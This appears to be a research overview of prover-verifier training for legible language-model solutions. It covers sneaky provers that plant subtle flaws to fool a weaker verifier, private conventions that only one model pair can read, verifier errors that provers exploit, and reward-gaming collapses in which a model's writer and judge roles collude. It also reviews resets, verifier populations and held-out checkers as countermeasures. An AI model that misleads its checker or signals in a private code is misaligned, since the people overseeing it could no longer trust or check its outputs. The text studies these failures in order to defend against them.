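# Verifier resets, verifier populations and held-out checkers in prover-verifier training

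## Prover-verifier training and the problem of private conventions

Prover-verifier training teaches a strong language model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. The verifier, usually a much smaller model, reads a problem and the prover's solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Training rewards the prover when the verifier scores its solution highly, though the reward usually also depends on whether the solution is actually correct. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea in small-scale experiments on two algorithmic tasks. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to GPT-4-family language models solving grade-school maths problems.

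Prover-verifier training uses a verifier because a model trained only to reach right answers can do so without writing readable solutions. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for correct final answers, its solutions grew longer, worked each question in several ways and became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The solutions had lost legibility, which is how well a reader can judge from a written solution whether it is correct. A legible solution lets the reader check the result, but it need not explain how the model thought.

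### One problem and two solutions

In one of the sample problems that Kirchner and colleagues published, Tom and Jerry want to paint a living room of 600 square feet and two bedrooms of 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet, and they split the cost equally. The task is to work out how much each pays.

The rooms add up to 1,150 square feet. Dividing by 400 gives 2.875, so they need three gallons, which cost $150, or $75 each.

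The prover's solution, from late in training, gave an answer of $100 each. The prover found the total of 1,150 square feet, miscalculated 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25, rounded up to four gallons because only whole gallons can be bought, multiplied by $50 to get $200, and halved that. Every step after the division follows from the one before it, so a reader who checks those steps but trusts the quotient will accept the solution unless they notice that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet, which is more than the total.

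Training had rewarded the prover for making this mistake. Kirchner and colleagues used two prompts to give the same prover two roles. In the helpful role, it has to write a correct and convincing solution. In the sneaky role, it has to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer while keeping the explanation otherwise as coherent as possible. The verifier trains on the sneaky solutions because it would have little chance to learn where a plausible solution can go wrong if it saw only honest attempts. An automatic grader judges correctness only by comparing the final answer with the known one, so muddled working that happened to end at $75 would count as correct.

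Two properties define success. Write v(x, z) for the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, when it reads problem x and solution z.

- Completeness: for every problem x, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover of the same model family, if the solution is incorrect, the verifier gives it a score of 0.

Completeness requires the verifier to accept the $75 solution, and soundness requires it to reject the $100 solution and every other wrong solution that any such prover could write. Anil and colleagues took both notions from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a weak but trusted checker can learn from a powerful but untrusted prover. No neural network meets either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues settled for a helpful prover that is correct with high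 probability and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks.

Soundness covers every prover in a family, but completeness and soundness each concern only one verifier. A prover and verifier could satisfy both properties even if no one else could check the prover's solutions.

### Levers and strangers

Researchers who train game-playing agents found a similar gap in zero-shot coordination, the task of cooperating with a partner one has never trained or practiced with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with a lever game in which the gap is easy to calculate. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they receive its reward; otherwise, they get nothing. Nine of the levers have a reward of 1.0 and one has a reward of 0.9. The levers have no labels or positions, so players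 can tell them apart only by their rewards.

Suppose two players train together, which is called self-play. They get the highest payoff when both choose the same 1.0 lever, so they will settle on one of those nine and not on the 0.9 lever. Which of the nine they settle on is an accident of the training run. If one of these players is then matched with a player from a separate run, their choices coincide one time in nine, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random do equally badly. The best choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because both players can identify it as the only one of its kind, and if both choose it they get 0.9 every time.

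Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called other-play. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected payoff when the two players follow strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, a relabelling shuffles the nine 1.0 levers, so a pair that relies on one of them matches one time in nine. The 0.9 lever stays in place, so a pair that chooses it still earns 0.9. In simulations with 30 random seeds, other-play agents earned 0.9 with both their training partners and partners from other runs. Self-play agents earned 1.0 in training but failed with partners from other runs.

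Training with many partners does not by itself prevent private conventions. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, considered an agent that learns the best response to a population of self-play partners. No partner in that population ever pulls the 0.9 lever, so the agent has no reason to pull it and chooses at random among the other nine. They also found that in some games two incompatible strategies score equally well under the other-play objective, and other-play has no consistent way to choose between them.

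The lever game illustrates two measurements that recur in this subject. An agent's self-play score is its performance with the partner it trained with, and its cross-play score is its performance with a partner from a separate training run. In the lever game, the self-play score is 1.0 and the cross-play score is 0.11. A gap this large suggests that the agent's success depends on conventions it shares only with its training partner.

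Gaps this large also appear in more complex games. In the card game Hanabi, each player sees the other's cards but not their own, and the two must build up stacks of cards in the right order using a limited number of hints about colour and number. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by the same standard self-play method, varying only the network architecture and the random seed. Out of a maximum score of 25, the agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one badly matched pair, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play the second card.

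Other-play with relabelled card colours raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93. It did not remove every private convention. One of the resulting agents used a hint about any colour to mean "play the fifth card". Relabelling the colours cannot disrupt this signal, because it means the same thing whichever colour is named. A countermeasure of this kind works only against the arbitrary choices that it varies.

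Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board-game club play with two of the agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Part of the drop must come from the players, who were not experts and averaged below 20 even with the better agent. Still, a partner trained the same way with a new seed was evidently a much easier test than a person, which matters when choosing a checker for a prover.

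### Signals whose meaning is arbitrary

A verifier reads a message, and the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, isolates this part of the problem. A speaker sees an object and sends a symbol. A listener sees only the symbol and guesses the object. Both win if the guess is right. *Convention for One* (2026) sets out the smallest version, with two states of the world, two signals and two acts. Signal a can stand for state 1 and b for state 2, or the other way round. Either code works equally well, as long as both players use the same one.

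If a speaker from one trained pair meets a listener from another, they either share a code and always succeed or hold opposite codes and always fail. A larger game with ten objects and ten symbols has 3,628,800 perfect codes. If every code is equally likely to emerge, two separate runs will agree on one object out of ten on average, so the listener does no better than guessing. No code stands out from the rest as the 0.9 lever does.

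Neural networks play the same game with longer messages. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), the speaker sees a target such as a car and builds a message out of meaningless symbols, for instance "22 2 0", and the listener must pick the car out from distractors. *Emergent Communication* (2022) splits the training loss for such games into two terms. The first measures whether each message refers to a unique object. The second, called the co-adaptation loss, measures how well the speaker's and the listener's readings of the messages align. A new listener makes the second term worse but leaves the first unchanged, since the first depends only on the speaker's messages. A speaker can therefore be useless to a new listener even when each of its messages refers to a unique object.

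Lewis called these codes conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes a Lewisian convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is arbitrary because another solution would have worked as well, and self-perpetuating because nobody gains by departing from it alone. For the same reason, once a speaker and a listener share a code that works, neither can raise their common reward by changing only its own half, so training the same pair further does not push them towards a code that outsiders would understand.

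### From symbols to written solutions

A prover writes its solution in English and arithmetic, which already have public meanings, unlike the moves in the games. Plain working that anyone can follow is something like the 0.9 lever. But a prover could still add private conventions to a public language. *Convention for One* gives the example of a man who writes "CER" for cereal on his shopping lists. The abbreviation builds on ordinary English, but nobody else can be certain what it means.

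Suppose that, in one batch of prover-verifier training on problems like the paint problem, the correct solutions happen to end more often with a sentence that restates the question. The verifier learns to score solutions with that ending a little higher. Training then rewards the prover for using the ending, so it becomes more frequent. At first the ending is a tell, a surface feature that correlates with correctness, so the verifier can use it instead of checking the solution. Kirchner and colleagues warn that a verifier may learn the format of good solutions when format is easier to learn than correctness. If the two models keep adjusting to each other, a process called co-adaptation, the ending can come to mean "accept this" to that pair and nothing in particular to any other reader. It is then a private convention, a signal that got its meaning from training one pair together.

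A good objection to this account is that prover-verifier training, unlike lever and signalling games, is not fully cooperative. If some phrase made the verifier accept anything, a prover in the sneaky role would earn reward by adding the phrase to wrong solutions, and a verifier then trained on those solutions would learn to discount it. A verifier that accepts any solution containing the phrase also fails the definition of soundness, because a prover can add the phrase to a wrong solution.

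The objection has force, but training explores a limited number of sneaky solutions, and a phrase that none of them exploits survives. The objection also doesn't apply to private notation. A prover could compress the paint calculation into a shorthand that only its verifier can decode and check. Wrong solutions in the shorthand would fail and right ones would pass, so completeness and soundness would both hold even though no one else could read the solutions. The lever game and Hanabi show only that training a pair together can produce such signals when nothing discourages them. Finding out how often language models develop either kind would take experiments on language models.

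The question matters because the verifier usually stands in for another reader. Kirchner and colleagues used small models as a proxy for human readers, partly because human checking does not scale and partly in the hope that solutions a weaker model can verify will also be easier for people. If the prover and verifier develop a private convention, the verifier's approval is no longer good evidence that a person could check the solution. A person may fail to follow a correct solution, or may trust a wrong one that the verifier approved because of a turn of phrase. A different model used as the checker has the same difficulty, because it has not learned the pair's signals. The problem does not show up in the verifier's training scores, which are a kind of self-play score and rise whether the prover is becoming clearer or only better suited to that verifier.

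Researchers have three main countermeasures to private conventions. The first is to reset the verifier. In each round of training, the verifier trains on prover outputs and the prover then trains against that verifier. A reset returns the verifier to its starting weights at the start of each round, so it has to relearn its side of any shared code. The second is to spread the prover's reward over a population of verifiers that differ in seed, data, size or model family, so that a signal only one of them understands earns the prover less reward. The third is to use held-out checkers, which are models or people whose judgements were never used in the prover's training. They don't prevent private conventions, but their judgements provide the equivalent of a cross-play score for the finished prover.

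## Three ways a prover and a verifier come to depend on each other

A verifier can come to approve solutions for reasons that an outside reader would not accept. This can happen because the verifier adapts to the prover's habits, the prover adapts to the verifier's mistakes, or each adapts to the other. The training scores may look the same in all three cases, even though an outside reader would see something different in each. A countermeasure that works against one problem may do little against another.

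### Tells, exploited errors and private conventions

A verifier that adapts to the prover's habits is relying on a tell. If the helpful prover numbers its steps and the sneaky prover writes in paragraphs, a verifier can judge both well by accepting numbered steps and rejecting paragraphs, without doing any arithmetic. An outside reader could still check the solutions just as easily, but the verifier's scores would be surprising. It would reject the correct $75 solution to the paint problem if it came in paragraphs, and accept the wrong $100 solution if its steps were numbered.

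A prover exploits a verifier's error when it learns to write a kind of wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. This can happen without any change in the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues published several wrong solutions that scored well with their verifiers. In one problem, Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them, which leaves 48. The solution discusses what lemonade is, whether Alex's relatives put pressure on him, and the workings of fate, but never reaches 48. Another solution adds 45 and 90 minutes to get 110, converts three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33.

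Here an outside reader can see that a solution is obviously bad even though the verifier gave it a very high score. Being able to see this protects the reader only as long as people and the verifier make different mistakes. The $100 paint solution came from a later round, and a person in a hurry might also miss its wrong quotient.

A private convention requires both models to change. For the paint problem, the prover might begin to write "1150 G3 H75", while the verifier learns that G means the gallons after rounding up and H means each person's half of the cost. The verifier can then properly check that three gallons cover 1,150 square feet and that half of $150 is $75. An outside reader gets a correct answer but can't follow the working.

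### Who chooses first

Anil and colleagues designed a game in which the prover's and verifier's objectives sometimes conflict. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question, and its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log q, where q is the probability the verifier gave to "yes", whether or not that is correct. The objectives therefore align when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover can lower its loss only by misleading the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues split these two situations between two prompts, one for a helpful prover and one for a sneaky prover.

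Whether this conflict leads to honest checking depends on the order of events. Each player chooses a strategy, which for a neural network means its weights. The players can choose at the same time or one after the other, and the problem can appear before, between or after their choices, which makes eight possible orders. An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. For each order, Anil and colleagues asked whether the equilibria are the same as the sound and complete protocols. Where one player goes first, they used the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader chooses knowing that the follower will make its best reply.

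In four of the eight orders, the verifier receives the problem before it chooses a strategy. It can then adopt "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right for that problem, so it doesn't need the prover.

In another order, the prover chooses first, the verifier second, and the problem comes last. The prover then does best by sending nothing useful. Suppose the problem is a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, where 1 means yes. If the prover honestly sends the bit, the verifier's best reply is to believe it. Whenever the bit is 0, the verifier then gives "yes" a probability of zero, and the prover's loss, −log 0, is infinite. If the prover instead sends the same blank message every time, the verifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, and the prover's loss is log 2, about 0.69. Anil and colleagues called this failure "flood-the-zone", after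 the political tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can no longer tell what is true.

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, before the problem appears, every sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium, but so are some useless outcomes. For example, the prover may send junk messages that the verifier ignores. The prover gains nothing by sending better messages because the verifier would ignore those too, and the verifier gains nothing by reading junk. As in Lewis's signalling game, both must change together to reach a better code.

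Only the remaining two orders guarantee a sound and complete protocol at every equilibrium. In both, the verifier chooses its strategy first, before seeing the problem. The argument assumes that the verifier has at least one perfect strategy, which accepts a good proof whenever the answer is yes and accepts nothing when the answer is no. If the verifier commits to that strategy, the prover's best reply is to send good proofs where they exist, and the verifier's loss is zero.

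Suppose the verifier commits to a rule with a gap. If the rule is unsound, some message will make the verifier answer yes to a problem whose answer is no, and a prover that makes its best reply will send that message. If the rule is incomplete, no message can prove the answer to some problem whose answer is yes. Either way the verifier's loss is above zero and it would have done better to commit to the perfect strategy, so no rule with a gap can be part of an equilibrium.

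This argument rules out exploited errors and any tell that a prover can copy onto a wrong answer. Private conventions are still possible, because if two players swap the meanings of two messages and can both use the new code, they have another perfect protocol.

The guarantee also depends on the prover always finding its best reply, but in real training the prover has a limited number of steps. If it misses a gap in the verifier's rule, the gap doesn't raise the verifier's loss, so training doesn't push the verifier to close it. Aiming directly for the verifier-first equilibrium would require calculating how the prover's weights respond to every change in the verifier's, so Anil and colleagues instead updated the two networks in turn, looked for an ordinary simultaneous equilibrium, and then tested whether the verifier was sound. They warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium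 could behave unexpectedly.

They also had to keep the verifier from ignoring the prover early in training. Updating the verifier several times for each prover update helped, as did teaching the prover the task beforehand so that its first messages would correlate with the right answers. These early messages mostly indicated the answer without proving it, and the adversarial game had to turn them into proofs.

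Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar verifier-first theorem for their own game. The theorem assumes that a prover can be any fixed function from problems to solutions, but language models can represent only some of these functions, and their outputs are partly random. No theorem ensures that training such networks will find the equilibrium efficiently. They say that in practice researchers can train for an approximate equilibrium that holds only against small changes of strategy.

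### The limits of a single message

Even with perfect training, the guarantee covers only protocols in which the prover sends one message and the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that these conditions limit the verifier to problems in the class NP, those for which every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check. Interactive proofs with several rounds of questions and some chance of error can handle the class PSPACE, which contains NP and which most computer scientists believe to be much larger.

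Once the verifier can make errors, valid protocols and equilibria no longer match. In Hammond and Adam-Day's counterexample, each problem is a number from 0 to 3, and the correct answer is "yes" if the number is odd. The verifier chooses between two rules at random. With probability 5/8 it accepts messages 1 and 2, and with probability 3/8 it accepts messages 0 and 1. If the prover sends 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, the verifier always answers "yes" for odd numbers and wrongly answers "yes" for even numbers 3/8 of the time.

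None of the prover's three strategies wins a false "yes" more than 5/8 of the time. That makes the protocol valid, because the usual standard requires only that the two error rates add up to less than 1. But the protocol is not an equilibrium, because when the number is 2, the prover can raise its chance of a false "yes" from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending 2. Hammond and Adam-Day also claim that an equilibrium can be invalid, although their calculation for this claim is hard to reconcile with the strategies they list.

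Their alternative lets the verifier ask questions over several rounds and replaces the average loss with the worst-case loss. A verifier with a low average loss judges most solutions correctly but may always misjudge a few, while one with a low worst-case loss has a low chance of error on every solution. This matters for rare signals, because a phrase that misleads the verifier on one problem in a thousand barely changes the average.

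Hammond and Adam-Day compared the protocols on two tasks. The first was to tell whether two small graphs have the same structure. Verifiers that questioned a single prover over several rounds came close to perfect accuracy on pairs that matched. Neither the one-message protocol nor a version in which the verifier questioned two provers brought any improvement. In a simple method for this task, the verifier picks a random node in one graph and asks the prover for its counterpart in the other. This is impossible if the verifier cannot send messages, and Hammond and Adam-Day consider it harder to learn with more than one prover.

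The second task used language models, with GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which judged whether Python programs met a written specification or contained a subtle bug. All the protocols gave somewhat higher accuracy than a verifier trained alone, and the two question-and-answer protocols gained most, about 11%. Most protocols also reduced the share of test problems that the verifier got wrong in all ten runs. These results give some support to using questions, but the worst-case guarantee remains theoretical, because the training in both experiments was simpler than in the theory.

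### Freezing the verifier

A verifier can reach high accuracy in training by spotting a giveaway in the prover's messages instead of checking them, so Anil and colleagues devised a harder test. After training, they froze the verifier's weights. In one version of the test, they kept training the prover against the frozen verifier. In the other, they used an optimiser to adjust the messages directly to maximise the verifier's score for "yes". In both versions, the verifier could no longer rely on the habits of the prover it had trained with.

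They ran the test on two tasks. The first was the hidden-bit problem with 16 possible tokens. The prover could never send token 1 when the bit was 0, or token 0 when the bit was 1. It could send the other tokens at any time, so those tokens proved nothing. The second task used 10-by-10-pixel images, each with one small plus sign in red or blue. The prover saw the whole image and argued for one particular colour, blue in the published examples. The verifier could view only parts of the image and relied on the prover to tell it where to look. For comparison, the researchers also trained cooperative pairs, in which the prover always argued for the true answer.

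Every verifier in the test had a recall of 1.0, meaning that it output yes whenever the correct answer was yes. Verifiers from the adversarial game also had a precision of 1.0, except against optimised messages in the image task, where it was 0.99. Verifiers trained cooperatively had a precision of 0.0 in both tasks and against both attacks.

The 0.0 reported as precision seems to be specificity, the share of "no" problems on which the verifier says no. Anil and colleagues use both names for the figure, and specificity fits the results because the cooperative verifiers said yes to everything under attack. Precision is the share of "yes" verdicts that are right, so a verifier that always says yes would score 0.5 when half of the true answers are yes.

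In the hidden-bit task, the cooperative verifier must have accepted some token that the prover could also send when the bit was 0. This does no harm when the prover is truthful, because any token can come to mean "yes", as in a signalling game. But this private convention failed as soon as training rewarded the prover for getting the verifier to say "yes" when the bit was 0.

Adversarial training leads to a different code. Anil and colleagues proved that in the hidden-bit game, with suitable learning rates and almost any starting point, the prover learns to send token 1 whenever the bit is 1, and the verifier learns to answer "yes" only to that token. Token 1 is like the 0.9 lever in the lever game. It is the only token the rules tie to a "yes", so separate training runs should agree on it.

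The code in the image task is probably less public. The prover's message is a list of 32 numbers, and the verifier learns how to turn them into positions for its four viewing windows. Anil and colleagues found that the message carried the location of the blue plus. If there was no blue plus, it carried the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier viewed that patch and rejected it. The verifier was therefore really checking the image, but nothing in the game determines which numbers stand for which locations. A verifier from a separate run would probably look in the wrong place, although they did not test this.

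Their test measures soundness, because it pairs the same verifier with a different prover. To detect private conventions, a test has to give the same prover's proofs to a different verifier. The adversarial role already stops the verifier from relying on signals that any prover could attach to a wrong answer, if those signals turn up during training, but it doesn't stop the prover and verifier from sharing a private code that carries real proofs.

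The figures also come from favourable conditions. In the hidden-bit task, training continued until the verifier passed the test. In the image task, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the researchers reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs.

### How the two roles can create a tell

The sneaky role can also give the verifier a shortcut. If the helpful prover is nearly always right and the sneaky prover nearly always wrong, the verifier can use any difference in their styles to tell which one wrote a solution, and so predict whether it is correct without checking it.

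Every 400 steps of prover training, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones, to measure how easy it was to recognise the author. They reported its ROC AUC, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen helpful solution above a randomly chosen sneaky one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

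The result depended on how they rewarded the prover. Under one reward, the value came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. Under the other, the two roles remained easy to tell apart in every round.

The reward that led to similar styles is called signed relative convincingness. For each problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and V′ is a solution's verifier score minus the batch average. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1, whether or not the solution is correct. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits its role (correct in the helpful role, wrong in the sneaky role) and −V′ for one that doesn't.

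Under the other reward, correctness-gated convincingness, a solution whose correctness fits its role receives its verifier score, V. Any other solution receives a constant penalty, which Kirchner and colleagues set at −2, below nearly all verifier scores.

The difference is easiest to see in an invented batch of four sneaky solutions. Their average score is zero, so V′ equals V.

| Sneaky solution | Verifier score | Signed relative reward | Correctness-gated reward |
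|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct and convincing | 0.8 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Wrong and convincing | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong and clumsy | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Correct and clumsy | −0.9 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Both rewards favour wrong but convincing solutions, but they treat clumsy wrong ones differently. Under the correctness-gated reward, a sneaky prover that moves from a convincing correct solution to a clumsy wrong one gains 1.5, so it can improve quickly just by getting answers wrong. Under the signed relative reward, the same move lowers its reward by 0.2. A wrong solution earns a positive reward only if the verifier scores it above the batch average, which keeps the sneaky prover close to the kinds of solutions the verifier already accepts.

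The training runs fit this explanation. Under the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, while its solutions became convincing more slowly than under the other reward. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the helpful and sneaky roles soon settled into distinct styles. The next verifier could then learn to recognize the styles instead of checking the mathematics, and it would be poorly prepared for a sneaky prover that wrote in the helpful style.

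The verifier-first theorem assumes that any solution that fits its role earns more than any solution that does not. The correctness-gated reward meets this condition, but it worked worse than the signed relative reward, which deliberately breaks it. As the table shows, under the signed relative reward a convincing correct solution earns more in the sneaky role than a clumsy wrong one. Even if a reward is right at equilibrium, training with it can lead somewhere else.

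The link between separable styles and weaker verifiers is still a hypothesis. Kirchner and colleagues did not vary style on its own, and they chose the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data to suit the signed relative reward, which may have put the other reward at a disadvantage. A score near 0.5 means only that a very small classifier could not tell the two roles apart, and a larger verifier might find a subtler difference. The classifier would also score 0.5 if both roles wrote in the same private shorthand, because it compares them with each other and not with ordinary writing.

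### When one model plays both parts

Joint training can also go wrong without a sneaky role. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single four-billion-parameter language model both to write programs and to judge pairs of its own programs. As a writer, the model earned 1 if its program passed every test and 0 otherwise. As a judge, it scored both programs in a pair, and its reward depended on how close the scores were to the truth. The writer's reward did not depend on the judge's scores, so this was not a full prover-verifier game. Even so, Singh and colleagues describe two ways the writer and judge can collude to earn reward without getting better at either task.

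In the "safe bet" collapse, the judge gives every program a middling score. Its score v ranges from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward for each program were 1 − |v − y|, a score of 0.5 would always earn 0.5. A judge that couldn't tell whether a program works would earn the same on average by guessing 0 or 1, but would sometimes earn nothing. Training would therefore do little to push an uncertain judge away from the middle.

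Singh and colleagues remedy this with a threshold that rewards the judge only if its score is within 0.2 of the truth, meaning at least 0.8 for a correct program or at most 0.2 for a wrong one. They report that in a variant that judged programs one at a time, leaving out the threshold made the model's program writing collapse as well.

The "empty solution" loop starts when the judge trains on pairs of wrong programs. The judge can get full marks by scoring both at 0, which is easy when the programs are blank or trivially broken. The model may then drift towards writing such programs. The writer gets no reward for them, so the drift presumably comes through the weights it shares with the judge. Singh and colleagues prevent the loop by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. They don't report how often either collapse occurs without these safeguards.

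The judge is right to reject an empty program, and any outside reader can see that the program is wrong, so it is not a private convention. The prover and the judge share an easy task instead. Kirchner and colleagues' training protects against this to some extent, because their verifier learns from equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and the helpful prover loses reward for wrong answers.

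Singh and colleagues also found that it helped to let the two parts change together. On three programming benchmarks, a model that learned to judge its own current programs did better than one that learned from programs stored before training began. However, each model judged only programs it had written itself, so these are a kind of self-play score and can't be used to distinguish better judgement from a closer fit between the model's writing and its judging.

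## Resetting the listener in signalling games

A prover loses reward whenever a verifier has to learn its private code from scratch. If that happens often enough, training should favour codes that are quick to learn. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, tested this in a signalling game, where the speaker corresponds to the prover and the listener to the verifier. The game is fully cooperative and has no sneaky role, so the results are evidence about private conventions, not exploited errors.

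### Fifty listeners in a row

The game has 32 objects, one for each combination of eight colours and four shapes. The speaker sees a target object, such as a yellow star, and sends a message of two symbols from an alphabet of eight. The listener sees the message and five objects (the target and four random distractors) and picks one. Both players earn 1 if the listener picks the target and 0 otherwise. The training objective also includes a small entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices so that both players keep exploring.

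Under the reset schedule, a listener with new random weights replaces the old one every 6,000 iterations, while the speaker keeps what it has learned. The speaker trains with 50 listeners in total, over 300,000 iterations. In the comparison runs, it trains with the same listener for all 300,000 iterations. Li and Bowling ran each version 1,000 times.

The trained pairs in both versions ended with a success rate of around 97%, so Li and Bowling compared the versions by measuring two properties of the languages.

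They first measured how easy the language was to teach. They froze the speaker, made it always send its most likely message for each object, and trained 30 new listeners with it for 1,000 iterations. They counted a language as easier to teach if the new listeners' success rose faster.

The second was topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects have similar messages. For every pair of objects, Li and Bowling calculated how alike the objects were and how many symbols differed between their messages. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these two measures, with the sign set so that higher values mean more structure. A yellow star and a yellow circle share a colour, so in a well-structured language their messages differ by only one symbol.

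To check that more regular languages are easier to learn, Li and Bowling wrote a perfectly regular language, with a topographic similarity of 1.0, and 100 scrambled versions that assigned the same messages to objects at random. The scrambled versions averaged 0.13, and new listeners learned them much more slowly.

With resets, the speaker's language became easier to teach during training, and its topographic similarity rose to 0.59. Without them, the language became harder to teach and its topographic similarity fell to 0.51. This decline is a clear case of co-adaptation, because the pair kept succeeding while its language became harder for a new listener to learn. The gain from resets was modest, and the average language remained far from regular. Li and Bowling found the same trends in a larger game with 512 objects.

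One published example from the reset runs is a language with an unusually high score of 0.97. Its first symbol gives the colour and its second gives the shape, so "gd" is a yellow star and "hb" is a blue triangle. The most structured language from the runs without resets scored 0.83. It has three different symbols for "star" and the same message for green and pink triangles.

### Replacing listeners gradually or all at once

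A group of listeners with different amounts of experience might work even better, because the speaker would always have some novices to teach and would never have all its listeners replaced at once. Li and Bowling tried this with two and with ten listeners, and gave the speaker the average of their rewards. In the staggered version, each listener still lasted 6,000 iterations, but they were replaced one at a time, every 3,000 iterations with two listeners and every 600 with ten. In the simultaneous version, all the listeners were reset together.

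| Listeners | Resets | Final topographic similarity |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | None | 0.51 |
| 1 | Every 6,000 iterations | 0.59 |
| 2 | None | 0.53 |
| 2 | Staggered | 0.57 |
| 2 | Simultaneous | 0.59 |
| 10 | None | Rose slightly |
| 10 | Staggered | About 0.56 |
| 10 | Simultaneous | 0.59 |

Li and Bowling were surprised to find that gradual replacement weakened the effect. Among the staggered schedules, the language was easiest to teach with one listener, harder with two and harder still with ten. With ten listeners, simultaneous resets did better than staggered ones on both measures. With two, the results for ease of teaching were mixed. New listeners learned slightly faster at first under simultaneous resets but did better under staggered ones after about 200 iterations.

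Larger groups without resets also produced languages that were somewhat easier to teach and more structured, but the gain was much smaller than with resets. The extra listeners add little variety because they have the same architecture and hear the same messages, so they can all learn the same private code. Staggered replacement is not always so weak, though. *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) reports that languages became more structured when some agents in a population were periodically reset.

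Li and Bowling explain the difference by how much each replacement disrupts the speaker. Replacing its only listener cuts the success rate to 20%, the same as guessing among five objects. Replacing one of two cuts it to about 55%, and replacing one of ten only to about 82%. When rewards are low, the entropy bonus has more influence, so the speaker tries other messages and may abandon parts of its old code. When nine of its ten listeners are experienced, the speaker would lose more reward by changing the code.

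The speaker's entropy jumped after abrupt replacements but showed no visible jump when ten listeners were replaced at staggered times. Li and Bowling found that new listeners had no visible effect when they halved the speaker's entropy bonus. This supports their explanation, but it also means they chose the setting for their main experiments because resets made a difference there.

### Two parts of the loss

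Mathieu Rita and colleagues, in *Emergent Communication*, worked out more exactly how the listener influences the speaker's language. In their version of the game, the listener has no list of candidates. It has to reconstruct the object from the message, and both players' loss is the average of −log ρ(x|m), where ρ(x|m) is the probability that the listener gives to the true object x after message m. They proved that this loss is the sum of an information loss and the co-adaptation loss:

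L = H(X|M) + E[D(ρ\*(·|M) ‖ ρ(·|M))]

The information loss, H(X|M), is the uncertainty about the object X that remains for someone who knows exactly how the speaker uses each message M. In the co-adaptation loss, ρ\* is the ideal listener, whose probabilities match the speaker's usage. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the actual listener's probabilities are from the ideal ones and is zero when they agree.

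Suppose the speaker uses one message for two equally likely objects, and the listener gives one a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. The loss is −log 0.9 for one object and −log 0.1 for the other, which averages 1.204 nats (natural-log units). The ideal listener would give each object 0.5 and have a loss of log 2, or 0.693. This 0.693 is the information loss, which no listener can remove because the speaker sends the same message for both objects. The remaining 0.511 is the co-adaptation loss, which comes from the listener's misplaced confidence.

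If the speaker instead gives each object its own message, but a new listener assigns probability 0.5 to each of the two objects, the information loss is zero and the entire loss of 0.693 is co-adaptation loss. The listener can remove this loss by learning the code.

The listener can reduce only the co-adaptation loss, while the speaker can reduce both losses. With an ideal listener, the speaker would only need to give each object its own message, so any of Li and Bowling's scrambled languages would work. The co-adaptation loss pushes the speaker towards messages that its current listener can decode. This pressure weakens as the listener approaches the ideal, and resetting the listener restores it.

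To estimate the two parts, Rita and colleagues froze the pair and trained a new "probe" listener until it stopped improving. The probe's loss approximates the information loss, and the original listener's loss beyond that is the co-adaptation loss. They trained the players on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values.

The information loss soon came close to zero for both training objects and new ones. The co-adaptation loss kept falling for the training objects but rose for the new ones. The speaker's messages were therefore unambiguous, but the listener had learned to interpret them in a way that worked only for the training objects. Rita and colleagues call this co-adaptation overfitting.

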